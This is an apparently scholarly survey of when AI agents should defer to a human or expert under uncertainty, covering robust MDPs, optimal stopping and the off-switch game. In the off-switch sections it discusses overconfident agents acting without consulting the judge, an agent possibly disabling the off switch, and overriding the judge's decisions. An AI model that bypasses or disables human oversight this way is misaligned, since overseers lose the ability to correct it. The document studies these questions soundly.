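An agent that knows little about its environment seems to have good reason to defer. In the one-decision robust example, with 10 for success, −40 for failure and a fee of 3 for deferring, the agent deferred because its own chance of failure could be as high as 0.20. The uncertainty applied only to the outcome of acting, since the expert's chance of failure was 0.02 in every model.

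An expert who works in the same poorly known environment may also do worse there. If the expert's failure chance can reach 0.16, deferring yields 2 in the worst case, or −1 after the fee, while acting yields 0. The robust agent should therefore act, so the added uncertainty here leads it to defer less.

### How much of the uncertainty the expert shares

Write f_A for the highest failure chance the agent considers possible for itself and f_E for the highest it considers possible for the expert. If the two can occur together, or if the agent simply compares worst case with worst case, it should defer when

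f_A − f_E > c/L,

which is 0.06 in the example. Extra uncertainty therefore favours deferral only if it raises f_A by more than it raises f_E.

Suppose an unfamiliar environment can raise the agent's failure chance of 0.05 by as much as x and the expert's 0.02 by as much as kx. The agent should defer when 0.03 + (1 − k)x > 0.06. If the environment doesn't affect the expert, k = 0 and the agent defers once x exceeds 0.03, when its own failure chance could exceed the earlier limit of 0.08. If k = 0.5, the agent defers once x exceeds 0.06. If k = 1, the agent never defers, however uncertain it is.

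An expert can also be more exposed than the agent. For example, a remote operator may see a site only through a camera that dust can cover. If k = 1.5 and the fee drops to 1, the required gap is 0.02. The agent should then defer in the familiar environment, where the gap is 0.03, but stop deferring once x exceeds 0.02.

### An agent that trusts its estimates

An agent that ignores model uncertainty can also defer less as its uncertainty grows. Suppose it has ten possible actions, each with a true failure chance of 0.10. Each action is worth 5 and deferring is worth 6, so the agent should defer. But it has tried each action only 50 times, and it picks the one with the lowest observed failure rate. There is about a 94% chance that at least one action has failed three times or fewer, which makes that action look worth 7 or more, so the agent acts. With 2,000 trials per action, it would act only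 about 1% of the time.

Decision theorists call this bias the optimizer's curse. Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik (2020), in *Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the bias draws an agent towards the states it knows least about, because its overestimates are largest there. They prove that an agent avoids the bias, on average, if it maximises its expected reward over a correct posterior distribution of models, with the model fixed for the whole task.

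Some experimental evidence suggests that agents that extrapolate from past rewards fail to ask for help. In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2025) trained agents on 60,000 images of handwritten digits. Naming the correct digit earned a reward of 1 and naming a wrong one earned nothing, while an eleventh action, described as asking for help, always earned 0.25. The agents were then shown pictures of clothing, so no digit could be correct. An agent using a single learned model of the rewards asked for help less than 2% of the time.

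Mohammedalamen and colleagues' cautious agent uses many neural networks trained on the same images. The networks agree about digits but tend to disagree about unfamiliar pictures. In each round of planning, the agent draws N of them and improves its policy against the average of the k lowest predictions. The researchers report that the agent became more cautious as they lowered k/N. In this task the reward for asking is the same for every picture, so all the uncertainty concerns the agent's own answer. The experiment doesn't test what happens when the help might also be poor.

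### Uncertainty about waiting

The same principle applies to when an agent defers. In the earlier example, where the check was correct 80% of the time, the agent escalated at once if its belief was below 0.60.

Now suppose the agent knows only that the check is correct between 70% and 90% of the time. In the worst case, waiting is worth less, so the agent should defer sooner, escalating at once at any belief below 0.72. Uncertainty about the expert has the opposite effect. If the agent knows the check's reliability but knows only that the expert is right with probability 0.80 to 0.95, the loss from escalating could be 3 instead of 1.5, and the threshold for escalating at once falls to 0.38. The agent should then run the check first in more cases, because a good result may mean that it doesn't need the expert at all.

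Economists study the first of these effects as optimal stopping with multiple priors, where each prior is one candidate probability model. In the economist Frank Riedel's version, as *Reflected Backward Stochastic Difference Equations with Finite State and their applications* (2010) describes it, the agent receives X_t if it stops at time t, and the value of its position is

V_t = max{ X_t, min over P of E_P[V_{t+1}] }.

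This is the robust Bellman equation with two options, to stop or to continue. The agent knows X_t when it decides, so the minimum applies only to the value of continuing. *Reflected Backward Stochastic Difference Equations and Optimal Stopping Problems under g-expectation* (2013) applies the equation to the sale of an asset. An owner who would hold the asset to the end if they trusted one model may sell earlier if they consider the worst of several.

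Huang and Yu (2021), in *Optimal Stopping under Model Ambiguity*, find a result in the same direction for an investor who can start a project at any time. The payoff from starting rises as the price of some asset falls, but the investor doesn't know how volatile that price is. Under certain conditions, an investor who dislikes ambiguity more starts sooner. In both examples the payoff from stopping (here, starting the project) is known, so the examples support earlier deferral to an expert of known quality, but not to one whose performance is as uncertain as the future.

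### When the agent can learn first

An agent may also be able to reduce its uncertainty by learning before it chooses. Epstein and Ji (2019) study this with two urns in *Optimal Learning under Robustness and Time-Consistency*. The first urn contains equal numbers of red and blue balls. In the second, the share of red is either ½ + α or ½ − α, and the agent knows only that the probability of ½ + α lies between (1 − ε)/2 and (1 + ε)/2. A larger ε means more ambiguity. The agent wins 1 if it correctly guesses the colour of a ball drawn from an urn of its choice. Before choosing, it can watch a noisy signal about the second urn, at a cost of κ per unit of time. The first urn is like an expert with a known success rate, and the second is like the agent's own policy.

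The best strategy depends on whether ε is below a cut-off of 2r̂ − 1. Here r̂ is the solution to l(r̂) = 2α³/(κσ²), where σ is the noise in the signal and l(r) = 2 log(r/(1 − r)) − 1/r + 1/(1 − r). If ε is at or above the cut-off, the agent should take the known urn immediately, without learning. If ε is below it, the agent should watch the signal until the evidence is strong enough in one direction and then bet on the unknown urn.

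With κ = 0.01, σ = 1 and α = 1/8, the cut-off is 0.0488. An agent with ε = 0.05 takes the known urn at once. If the signal is pure noise, an agent with ε = 0.04 learns for 0.609 units of time on average. Epstein and Ji prove that below the cut-off more ambiguity means longer learning, but the increase is tiny in this example, because their formula gives an average of about 0.607 with no ambiguity. The large change comes at the cut-off, where the learning time drops from about 0.61 to zero.

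Ambiguity can discourage learning because a robust agent also assumes the worst about future signals. If the evidence so far favours red, the agent predicts the next signal with the prior that gives blue the highest probability. It therefore expects to wait a long time for strong evidence, and when ambiguity is above the cut-off, that evidence no longer seems worth gathering.

In this model, an agent that starts learning never ends up choosing the known urn. This result assumes that the second urn is definitely unbalanced. Weak signals must then be noise, so they leave the agent in the same position as at the start, and if the known urn were the best choice now, it would have been the best choice then. Epstein and Ji expect the result to change if the second urn might also be balanced. In their more general theorem, an agent that initially leans towards one colour can learn for a while and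 then take the known option if its payoff is high enough. This is closer to the case of an agent that tries a task, does badly and defers.

The model also applies to a test of two hypotheses with no safe option. A compatible Bayesian is someone who holds just one of the agent's priors. If every compatible Bayesian would stop and accept the same hypothesis, the robust agent should too. But when the two kinds of error are equally bad, the robust agent may stop even though every compatible Bayesian would continue, because it trusts none of the forecasts of future signals that the individual Bayesians rely on. An agent that runs each of its candidate models separately and waits whenever waiting is best under all of them can therefore wait too long by its own worst-case standard.

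### Why the priors must be rectangular

Riedel's equation holds only if the set of priors is time-consistent, so that a plan that is best at the start remains best as the agent carries it out. Grand-Clément's example had two starting states, with A worth 1 − p and the gamble in B worth 2p − 1. If the gamble counts as acting and the certain 0 as deferring, the example shows how a plan can fail to remain best.

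Before the agent knows where it will start, its best plan is to act half the time in B, which guarantees 0.25. Once it learns it is in B, the reward in A no longer matters. The worst case for acting is now p = 0, so the agent abandons its plan and defers every time.

Epstein and Ji explain that the worst case at the start is one model for the whole plan, while the worst cases at later points can come from different models. The remedy is to add every combination of these later worst cases to the set, which makes it rectangular. In the example, p may then be 1 in A and 0 in B. The agent plans from the start to defer in B and keeps to the plan, but it secures 0 instead of 0.25. Consistency therefore lowers the agent's guarantee in this example and makes it defer more.

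Epstein and Ji defend time consistency as a guide for agents that cannot commit to a plan in advance, but they think an agent should plan again after something happens that it did not foresee.

### Seven ways to weigh the models

The worst case is only one basis for comparing acting with deferring. In each of the following three situations, the agent has two candidate models, one with a probability of 96% and the other with 4%.

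In the first case, acting is worth 7 in the likely model and 5.5 in the unlikely one, and deferring is worth 6 in both. The second case is the same except that acting is worth −35 in the unlikely model. In the third case, the unlikely model is an outage in which everyone fails. Acting is worth 4 normally and −40 in an outage. Deferring is worth 6 normally and −43 in an outage, because the agent still pays the fee.

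The table gives the choice under each criterion, with the value of acting first and that of deferring second.

| Criterion | Small rare loss | Large rare loss | Shared outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over models | act (6.94, 6) | defer (5.32, 6) | defer (2.24, 4.04) |
| Defer if it is better with probability above 20% | act (4%) | act (4%) | defer (96%) |
| Value reached with probability 95% | act (7, 6) | act (7, 6) | defer (4, 6) |
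| Half average, half mean of worst 5% | act (6.37, 6) | defer (−10.64, 6) | act (−14.48, −14.58) |
| Half worst case, half best case | act (6.25, 6) | defer (−14, 6) | act (−18, −18.5) |
| Worst case | defer (5.5, 6) | defer (−35, 6) | act (−40, −43) |
| Worst-case regret against the expert | defer (−0.5) | defer (−41) | defer (−2) |

The second criterion is Joshi and colleagues' rule with a safety threshold of 0.2. It gives the same answer in the first two situations because the probability that deferring is better is 4% in both. But in the second situation, acting is better than deferring by 1 in 96% of cases and worse by 41 in the other 4%, an average loss of 0.68. The percentile criterion in the next row has the same flaw. Lobo and colleagues criticise it for ignoring everything beyond its percentile, which can be disastrous when rare losses are large.

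They propose the fourth criterion, soft-robust, which combines the average over all models with the average over the worst few per cent, in proportions the user chooses. It distinguishes the small loss from the large one. In the shared outage it narrowly favours acting, because the fee makes deferring slightly worse in the models the criterion weights most heavily.

Under the worst-case rule, the agent defers in the first situation to avoid losing 0.5 in an improbable model, and gives up 0.94 on average. It would defer even if that model's probability were one in a million. If the agent's ambiguity set contains a model of this kind for nearly every state, the agent will defer nearly everywhere. In the shared outage, an agent following the same rule makes the opposite mistake and never defers, however much better the expert is on normal days, because the worst case is an outage, when the fee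 is wasted.

If the expert were free, both options would have a worst case of −40, and the worst-case rule couldn't choose between them. Robust MDPs with large ambiguity sets can have many such ties. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* gives an example with two actions, where the second is always twice as likely as the first to lead to the state with a reward. The first action's probability of leading there can be anywhere from 0 to 0.5. If it is 0, neither action reaches the reward, so every policy has a worst case of 0. But the second action is better in every other model.

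The paper's tie-break therefore selects the second action. When the set is rectangular by state, an undominated policy with the best worst case always exists, and the paper gives an algorithm that finds one with little more computation than ordinary robust planning. In the shared outage, the tie-break would select deferral if the expert were free, but a fee of even 0.01 removes the tie, and the agent acts.

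In the last row of the table, the expert serves as a baseline, as an existing policy does in the work of Petrik and colleagues. For each model, the agent subtracts the value of deferring from the value of acting, and it acts only if none of the differences is negative. In the shared outage example, the difference is −2 in normal conditions and +3 in an outage, so the agent defers. This comparison works well when the agent and expert share the uncertainty, but it is biased towards the expert, because the agent defers if acting is even slightly worse in a single model.

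### Criteria that allow backward planning

For a task with many steps, the agent also needs a criterion it can plan with. In *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026) determine which criteria satisfy a Bellman equation, the condition for planning backwards from state to state. They consider criteria that depend only on the probability distribution of a policy's value across models and that never rank a policy below one that does worse in every model. They also assume that the models form a convex set and the unknowns in different states are independent.

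If the true model stays the same throughout the task, only the worst case and the best case qualify. If a new model is drawn at random at every step, the average also qualifies. The percentile, the mean of the worst few per cent, and any mixture of the worst and best cases do not qualify in either setting.

Their example shows that backward steps can miscalculate even the average value when the model is fixed. A process gives a reward of 1 at each step and continues with an unknown probability X, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. With a discount factor of ½, its average value is 2 log 2, or about 1.386. A backward step should return the same number, but adding the reward of 1 to the discounted value of continuing, ½ × ½ × 1.386, gives only 1.347. This is because the step still uses ½, the original average of X, as the chance of continuing after the process has already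 continued once, which makes a high X more likely.

An agent that has succeeded at several stages has evidence that it is good at the task, but a plan based only on the current state cannot use that evidence. Lobo and colleagues use the example of chemotherapy, where a patient's present condition gives some information about how the patient responds to the drug. A planner that assumes a new model at every step cannot use this information and so may be too cautious. Keeping the model fixed makes the problem harder, and Lobo and colleagues show that finding the best policy under the soft-robust criterion is NP-hard.

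A planner can get around the theorem by adding information about past events to the state, or by applying a cautious criterion afresh at each step, although the overall objective is then harder to interpret. Joshi and colleagues' method works backwards by keeping a separate value for each sampled model. The theorem allows this, but the resulting policy need not be the best for the whole task under any single criterion.

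Huang and Yu take another approach to the mixture of worst and best case, showing how an agent can find a stopping rule that none of its later selves would want to change, given that the others follow it. *General Optimal Stopping without Time Consistency* (2026) instead uses the latest stopping time such that, at every earlier moment, some plan to stop later is better than stopping immediately. These approaches let an agent with inconsistent preferences follow a stable rule, but its original plan may still have looked better at the start.

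### How data shrink the ambiguity set

As records accumulate, the range of plausible failure chances narrows. Suppose the agent has observed a failure rate of 0.05 in n independent trials. Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound that holds with 95% confidence:

0.05 + √(ln 20 / (2n)).

In the one-decision example, the robust agent acts when this bound is no higher than 0.08. That requires n ≥ ln 20 / (2 × 0.03²), or about 1,665 trials. If the observed rate were 0.07, the agent would need about 14,979 trials, because the margin below 0.08 would be a third as wide and the number of trials grows with the inverse square of the margin.

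Hoeffding's inequality allows for the most variable outcome possible, one that fails half the time. Bounds that take into account that failures are rare need far fewer trials. The relative-entropy form of the Chernoff bound needs about 429 trials, and the Clopper–Pearson bound, which uses the exact binomial distribution, falls below 0.08 after 12 failures in 240 trials. An agent that uses Hoeffding's bound could therefore defer more than a thousand times only because the bound is loose.

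The number of trials needed also depends on how many situations the agent must learn about. Suppose there are 200, each with 500 records and an observed failure rate of 0.05. Hoeffding's upper bound on the failure rate is then about 0.105 in each, so the robust agent defers in all 200, even though acting looks better on its estimates. If the bounds must hold for all 200 at once with 95% confidence, a simple correction raises the requirement from 1,665 trials per situation to about 4,608. Lobo and colleagues note that ambiguity sets built from confidence regions are often very large and lead to overly cautious policies.

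The agent needs data on the expert too. If it has 400 records of its own decisions, Hoeffding's bound on its failure probability is 0.111, and acting secures 4.44. If it knows that the expert's failure probability is 0.02, deferring secures 6, so it should defer. But if it also has only 400 records of the expert's decisions, the bound on the expert's failure probability is 0.081 and deferring secures 2.94, so it should act. The same margin is added to both estimates, so it cancels, and the agent makes the choice it would have made from the estimates alone.

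These bounds assume that someone fixes the number of trials in advance. If an agent recalculates its bound after every case and starts acting as soon as the bound reaches 0.08, it will sometimes start after a lucky run, so its real confidence is below 95%. Epstein and Ji mention that fixed-sample methods generally let an analyst keep sampling until the desired conclusion appears. The agent can avoid this problem by using a wider bound that holds for all sample sizes at once.

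Deferral can also keep the set from shrinking. An agent that answers questions can record its own answer when it defers and compare it with the expert's. But an agent that treats patients or drives a vehicle sees only the outcome of the expert's action, so a robust agent of this kind that defers every case will never collect the 1,665 trials it needs. Someone has to let it act before its bound justifies acting, preferably under supervision or where a failure can be corrected.

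## What if the expert can be wrong?

The agents in the earlier examples knew what counted as success but were unsure how likely they were to achieve it. An agent can also be unsure whether its plan is worth carrying out, for example because its instructions left out something important. The person who gave the instructions may spot a bad plan, but may also mistakenly stop a good one.

### The off-switch game

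*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot whose plan is worth U to a person. The robot can carry out the plan, which yields U, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also propose the plan and wait for the person to permit it or press the off switch. The robot's only objective is the person's payoff, but it has only a probability distribution over U.

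Suppose the person is a perfect judge, who permits the plan when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Deferring then yields max(U, 0). Whatever U turns out to be, this is at least U and at least 0, so the same holds on average:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

Deferring to a perfect judge is never worse than acting or stopping. It is strictly better if the action's utility U could be positive or negative, because the judge sometimes overrules the agent's best guess, and only when that guess is wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this result to the theorem that free information never has a negative expected value.

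Suppose the plan is worth 10 with probability 0.6 and −8 otherwise. Acting has an expected value of 6 − 3.2 = 2.8, stopping is worth 0, and deferring to a perfect judge is worth 6 before any fee. Deferring gains 3.2 over acting because the judge blocks bad plans, so the agent should pay a fee of at most 3.2. If the plan were good with probability 0.99, the gain would be only 0.08, and any fee above that would make acting better.

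Deferring helps only because the person's decision depends on U. If they pressed the switch at random, deferring would be a mixture of acting and stopping, which can't be worth more than the better of the two. With a coin toss, deferring would be worth 1.4.

### Judges who make mistakes

Now let the judge decide wrongly with probability e, which is 1 − q in the earlier notation, on good and bad plans alike. Deferring is worth

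0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 8 × e = 6 − 9.2e.

This is more than 2.8 only if e is below 3.2/9.2, or about 35%. With a fee of 1, the limit drops to about 24%.

The one-shot threshold for a fallible expert would have put the first limit at 40%, because the agent is right 60% of the time, but it assumes that every mistake loses the same amount, L. Here, stopping a good plan loses 10 and permitting a bad one loses 8, so the agent should estimate the two error rates separately. If the expert stops 10% of good plans and permits 40% of bad ones, deferring is worth 4.12. If the two rates are swapped, deferring is worth 3.28.

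A short record leaves the judge's error rate uncertain, as it did Friday's accuracy. If the judge was wrong in 2 of 10 past cases, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate extends to about 56%. At that rate, deferring is worth only 0.88, so an agent that plans for the worst case should act.

People probably make fewer mistakes when the stakes are obvious. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with a judge who permits a plan of utility U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. Most mistakes occur when U is close to 0 and the decision matters little. With β = 4, the judge would stop 8% of the good plans in the example and permit 12% of the bad ones, and deferring would be worth 5.16. Acting becomes better than deferring when β reaches about 15.

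If the agent's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring over the agent's best alternative is

σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π(U) is the chance that the judge permits a plan worth U, π′ is its slope, and C is the event that the judge overrules the agent's best guess. The first term is large when the agent is very uncertain and the judge responds strongly to the plan's worth. The second term is what the agent would lose if the judge overruled it for reasons unrelated to U.

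Suppose μ = 1 and the judge perceives U with a normally distributed error with standard deviation 1. If the agent's own standard deviation is 2, the two terms are 0.65 and 0.33, so the agent should defer. If its standard deviation is 0.5, the terms are 0.06 and 0.19, so the agent should act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and the toddler is a very poor judge of driving, so the car shouldn't offer an off switch.

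This argument's weakness is that σ comes from the agent. An agent that admits its plan could be bad does best to defer to a perfect judge who charges no fee, but whether it defers to a fallible judge depends on its own probabilities, which may be wrong. In the example with e = 0.1, the agent should defer if the probability that its plan is good is below about 0.88. If the agent puts that probability at 0.95 when it is really 0.60, it will act, for an expected payoff of 2.8, when deferring would give 5.08. Its overestimate keeps it from consulting the judge, who could have corrected the error.

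Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an overconfident agent will be difficult to correct. But in their simulations, making the agent less certain than its evidence warrants strengthened its incentive to defer and lowered the value it produced, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. They also note that the judge in their model is the agent's only source of information about U. If there were another source, the agent might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

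### Limited discernment and incomplete preferences

*The Off-Switch Game* takes the agent's belief about U as given. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), the agent learns this belief from a person's comparisons of pairs of options. The agent uses the answers to fit a probability distribution over the person's possible utility functions. It then looks for an option that improves on the status quo, and can implement that option, keep the status quo, or defer.

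The person is "bounded-rational", meaning that a random error distorts the utility of each option, so the person often confuses options of similar worth but seldom very different ones. Benavoli and colleagues prove that an agent with no uncertainty about the person's utilities should never defer to such a person, because it already knows which option is better and the person will sometimes pick the other. An uncertain agent should defer when the expected payoff of deferring, allowing for the person's mistakes, is at least as high as that of its best alternative. Uncertainty is therefore necessary for deferral but not sufficient, as in the example of the agent with a standard deviation of 0.5.

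The proof assumes that the agent knows how large the person's errors tend to be, that the person answers honestly, and that communication carries no penalty. If each message carries a penalty, an agent without uncertainty should not defer even to a perfect judge.

The form of the errors matters too. In a second version, the person declines to choose between options whose utilities differ by less than a fixed limit, and always chooses correctly otherwise. An agent without uncertainty then loses by deferring only when the difference is below that limit. An agent that has to estimate a person's reliability should therefore record both how often the person was wrong and how close the options were.

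Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which the agent saw 30 error-prone comparisons. An agent that used only the single most probable utility function never deferred. Three agents that approximated the whole distribution did defer, and their decisions differed little. They take this as a reason to avoid neural networks that give only point predictions. The result is an equally good reason to avoid any other point estimate, but not to avoid a network that reports its uncertainty. The simulations also do little to address the objection about overconfidence, because the simulated utilities came from the same family of models that the agents used.

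A person may also be unable to rank two options because they are good in different ways. For example, a customer-service manager may have to choose between a refund that keeps a customer and a refusal that follows company policy. If the agent's questionnaire requires a choice, the manager may choose differently on different days. Benavoli and colleagues argue that the agent will mistake these reversals for bounded rationality. It would then set q too low and defer too rarely, although the manager has made no mistake. They recommend letting people answer that two options are incomparable and learning several utility functions instead of one.

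### When the records leave something out

An agent often has to estimate both its own reliability and the expert's from past cases. This is difficult if the expert acted on information that nobody recorded. For example, a doctor may choose a treatment because a patient looks frail, without recording the frailty. If frailty also affects recovery, it is a hidden confounder, and the records will misrepresent how well the treatment works.

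*Confounding-Robust Deferral Policy Learning* (Gao and Yin, 2025) gives an example, restated here with benefits in place of risks. Half of all patients have an unrecorded trait. For patients with the trait, treatment is worth 2 and no treatment is worth 0. For patients without the trait, treatment is worth 0 and no treatment is worth 1. The doctor can detect the trait, but not reliably, and treats 80% of the patients who have it and 20% of those who don't.

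Treating everyone would be worth 1 on average, while the doctor's decisions are worth 1.2. But 80% of the treated patients in the records have the trait, so their average benefit is 1.6. An agent that takes the records at face value will expect that benefit for everyone, so it will treat everyone and do worse than the doctor.

To guard against this, the agent needs a limit on how much the hidden trait could have influenced the doctor. Gao and Yin use a bound Γ on the ratio between the odds of treatment given everything the doctor saw and the odds given the records alone. In the example, the odds of treatment are even given the records alone, but the true odds are 4 to 1 with the trait and 1 to 4 without it, so Γ = 4.

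The bound turns each estimate into a range. To estimate the value of treating everyone, an analyst weights each treated patient by w, which is 1 divided by the chance of treatment according to the records. That chance is 0.5, so w = 2. The true weight W can be anywhere in the range

1 + (w − 1)/Γ ≤ W ≤ 1 + Γ(w − 1),

which here is 1.25 to 5. The lowest estimate gives the weight 1.25 to the 80% of treated patients who did well and the weight 5 to the 20% who did badly. The two groups then count equally, and the average benefit is 1.

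| Policy | Value suggested by the records | Range with Γ = 4 | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 1.6 | 1.00 to 1.88 | 1.0 |
| Treat nobody | 0.8 | 0.50 to 0.94 | 0.5 |
| Let the doctor decide | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The doctor's value is a single number, not a range, because the doctor's own decisions produced the records, so their average result needs no reweighting. This holds only if future doctors see as much and decide as well as the doctor in the records. The agent compares the lowest value of its own policy with the doctor's value minus the fee. Here it should defer if the fee is below 0.2. With no fee, it should defer if Γ is above about 2.7.

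The choice of Γ is therefore decisive, and it generally can't be determined from the records alone. Gao and Yin learn the agent's policy and the deferral rule together by minimising the worst-case result relative to an existing policy. They prove that with enough records and a valid Γ, an improvement in the worst case implies a real improvement with high probability. Ghoummaid and Shalit, in *When to Act and When to Ask* (2024), apply the same kind of bound to treatment decisions. They use it to set robust costs for training a classifier that can defer, building on Mozannar and Sontag's method, and prove that the resulting policy can be better than either the model or the expert alone.

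Other methods base deferral only on overlap between the ranges for the treatments. *Quantifying Ignorance in Individual-Level Causal-Effect Estimates under Hidden Confounding* (2021) proposes deferring when the range for the treatment's effect includes zero, as does *B-Learner* (2023). In *A Causal Target for Learning to Defer Under Hidden Confounding* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the amount of overlap determines the probability of deferral. In the example the ranges don't overlap, since treatment is better by at least 0.06. An agent that defers only when the effect's range includes zero would therefore treat everyone and get 1, although the doctor would get 1.2. The ranges show which single treatment is better on average, but not whether the doctor can tell which patients need it.

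*Quantifying Ignorance* tested its deferral rule on a partly synthetic dataset with one variable hidden. As the agent deferred more, the error rate of its remaining recommendations fell. This is evidence that the rule selects cases the agent is more likely to get wrong, but the test doesn't show that an expert would have decided those cases better.

Gao and Yin measured the results of the agent and the experts together. In a synthetic test with a true log Γ of 2.5, their method did better than the simulated experts when the assumed value was near the true one. A robust agent that couldn't defer almost never matched the experts. They then used real loan applications and records from a stroke trial, with three simulated decision-makers and a fee of 0.1. Two rarely used unrecorded information, and the third used more. The method worked best when Γ was correct for each decision-maker. When Γ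 was too high, it gained less but still reliably improved on the baseline of never treating. Methods that ignored hidden confounding also improved on the baseline for loans, but not consistently across settings.

In most of these tests, a formula based on Γ generated the experts' decisions, which favours a method built on the same formula. The exception used labels from five human annotators who judged whether sentences were scientific, and the researchers created the confounding by deleting selected records. Their method still had the best results over a wide range of Γ. An agent estimating an expert's reliability should keep a separate Γ for each expert and check whether deferral remains the better choice when Γ changes.

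### Learning from an imperfect controller

Industrial machines usually come with a working controller, and an agent learning to run the machine can consult it at any moment. *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (Berthelot, Preux and Akrour, 2026) compares five ways of consulting the controller. All five use the same learning algorithm, in which a network called the critic estimates the value of each action.

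IBRL compares the controller's action with the agent's and takes the one with the higher estimated value. JSRL lets the controller act first. In the curriculum version, the controller acts at the start of every episode, for a period that shrinks during training. In the training-time version, it acts only at the start of training. Residual SAC adds a limited correction to the controller's action. EDGE, the researchers' own method, chooses between the two actions at random, with a higher probability for the action with the higher score. An action's score is the lowest of several critics' estimates, minus a penalty for disagreement among them.

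The table shows the scores after a million training steps. The tasks are flying a simulated aircraft in a circle, controlling four tanks, running a glass furnace and making a simulated cheetah run.

| Task | No expert | IBRL | JSRL, curriculum | JSRL, training-time | Residual SAC | EDGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | −6,099 | 9,536 | 9,291 | 9,651 | 3,211 | 9,409 |
| Tanks | 243.1 | 239.4 | 239.0 | 237.2 | 250.4 | 242.7 |
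| Furnace | 5,406 | 5,413 | 5,405 | 5,409 | 5,424 | 5,416 |
| Cheetah | 666.9 | 813.5 | 817.5 | 773.5 | 738.8 | 751.2 |

Even a weak controller helped greatly on the aircraft task, where a mistake can end in a crash, but a good one made little difference on the tanks and the furnace. At least one method beat the controller on each of those two tasks, according to figures from Berthelot and colleagues, who nonetheless conclude that none did. The tank controller scored about 49% of the maximum of 500, or roughly 245, while Residual SAC scored 250.4. The furnace controller reached 80% of the score without an expert, or about 4,300, which is below every method in the table.

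They identify three ways the methods fail. One is IBRL's "critic blind spot". Wherever the critic rates the controller's action higher, the agent takes that action and collects no new data about its own, so it may miss that its own action has become the better one. This would explain why IBRL did slightly worse on the tanks than learning without an expert (p = 0.031), but the effect didn't appear on the furnace.

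Residual SAC fails when the controller is poor, because its limited correction can't repair large mistakes. The training-time version of JSRL fails when the controller is badly tuned during training, because the agent learns from poor data and can't consult the controller later. On the aircraft task, a badly tuned controller reduced this version's score from 9,651 to −6,590, below the score without any expert. Berthelot and colleagues contrast this version with EDGE, which keeps consulting the controller, but EDGE's score also fell, from 9,409 to −4,745. Consulting the bad controller throughout therefore prevented only a small part of the loss.

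The ranking changed again when the faults appeared after training. Residual SAC had the lowest score of the five methods on the aircraft task when everything worked, but it was the only one with a positive score when the controller's actions had a constant error or the agent's observations were noisy.

Berthelot and colleagues named the failures after seeing the results and used only four tasks, so their advice on which method to use needs further testing. The experiments do show that an expert's reliability in training can be a poor predictor of its reliability in use. An agent should therefore keep updating its estimate of q and sometimes act on its own even where it currently prefers the expert. EDGE's random choice does this, and removing it lowered the aircraft score by about 70%.

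### Correcting the expert's answer

Residual SAC treats the expert's action as something to improve on. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier et al., 2026) applies a similar idea to forecasts that the agent has to pay for. Its example is a weather model that follows daily changes in temperature well but always forecasts too high by the same amount. The model may seem not worth consulting because of its raw error, but subtracting that amount would make it useful.

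For instance, suppose a quantity is equally likely to be 0.3 or −0.3. The agent forecasts 0, so its squared error is 0.09. The expert's forecast is always 0.2 too high, so its squared error is 0.04, and the expert charges a fee of 0.06. If the agent would use the expert's forecast unchanged, the error and fee add up to 0.10, so it shouldn't ask. If it would first subtract 0.2 from the forecast, only the fee of 0.06 remains, so it should ask.

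In the general version, the agent forecasts h and the expert answers M. Before paying for the answer, the agent fixes a correction function Δ. Its final forecast is M + Δ(M − h), so the correction can depend on how far the two forecasts disagree. In the experiments, Δ is a cubic polynomial fitted partly to each expert's past answers and partly to those of all experts together.

The agent must decide whether an expert is worth asking before it has learned how to correct that expert's answers. Early errors in the correction may make a useful expert look bad, and if the agent then stops asking, it never gets the data to improve the correction. Montreuil and colleagues put an upper bound on the total error from unfinished corrections and allow for it when they estimate each expert's value. They also add a bonus for experts whose value is still uncertain. Over T rounds, the extra loss compared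 with knowing the best corrections and choices from the start grows no faster than roughly √T log T. The proof requires that the agent sees the true outcome every round, whether or not it asked, and that asking doesn't affect the outcome. It also assumes that, for each expert, one fixed rule gives the best correction in every context.

They tested the method on one synthetic and three weather datasets, against seven methods that use the experts' answers unchanged. On all four datasets, its cost, including fees, was 1.7% to 7.3% lower than the best alternative's. On the Jena weather dataset, they also raised the fee in steps to 50 times its original level. The method had the lowest cost at all six fee levels, and it asked in 96% of rounds at the lowest fee and 0.1% at the highest. When the researchers gave two other selection rules the same corrections, one did equally well on three of the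 four datasets, so most of the gain probably came from the corrections. The experts were simulated sensors and statistical models. People's errors may be less stable, in which case a correction fitted to old errors would add new ones.

An agent that can correct an expert's answers needs to estimate how predictable the errors are, as well as how frequent. In the off-switch example, adopting the decisions of a judge who is wrong 90% of the time would be worth −2.28, while reversing every decision would be worth 5.08. The judge's answer would be useless only at error rates between about 35% and 65%. But reversing the judge's decision gives the agent the final say, which is reasonable when the agent is buying a forecast but defeats the purpose of an off switch.

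## How often must an agent ask to avoid irreversible mistakes?

An agent that can recover from a bad choice can test its own policy by sometimes acting on it, as EDGE does. But if one wrong action can destroy a spacecraft or kill a patient, the agent has to learn from the expert which actions are safe. How often it must ask depends mainly on how much one answer reveals about other situations.

### Why trial and error fails

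*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a minimal example. In one environment, an agent gets a reward of 1 at every step as long as it takes action *a*. If it takes action *b*, it moves to a state where its reward is 0 forever, which Kosoy calls a trap. A second environment swaps *a* and *b*. The agent cannot know which environment it is in before it acts, so no algorithm does well in both.

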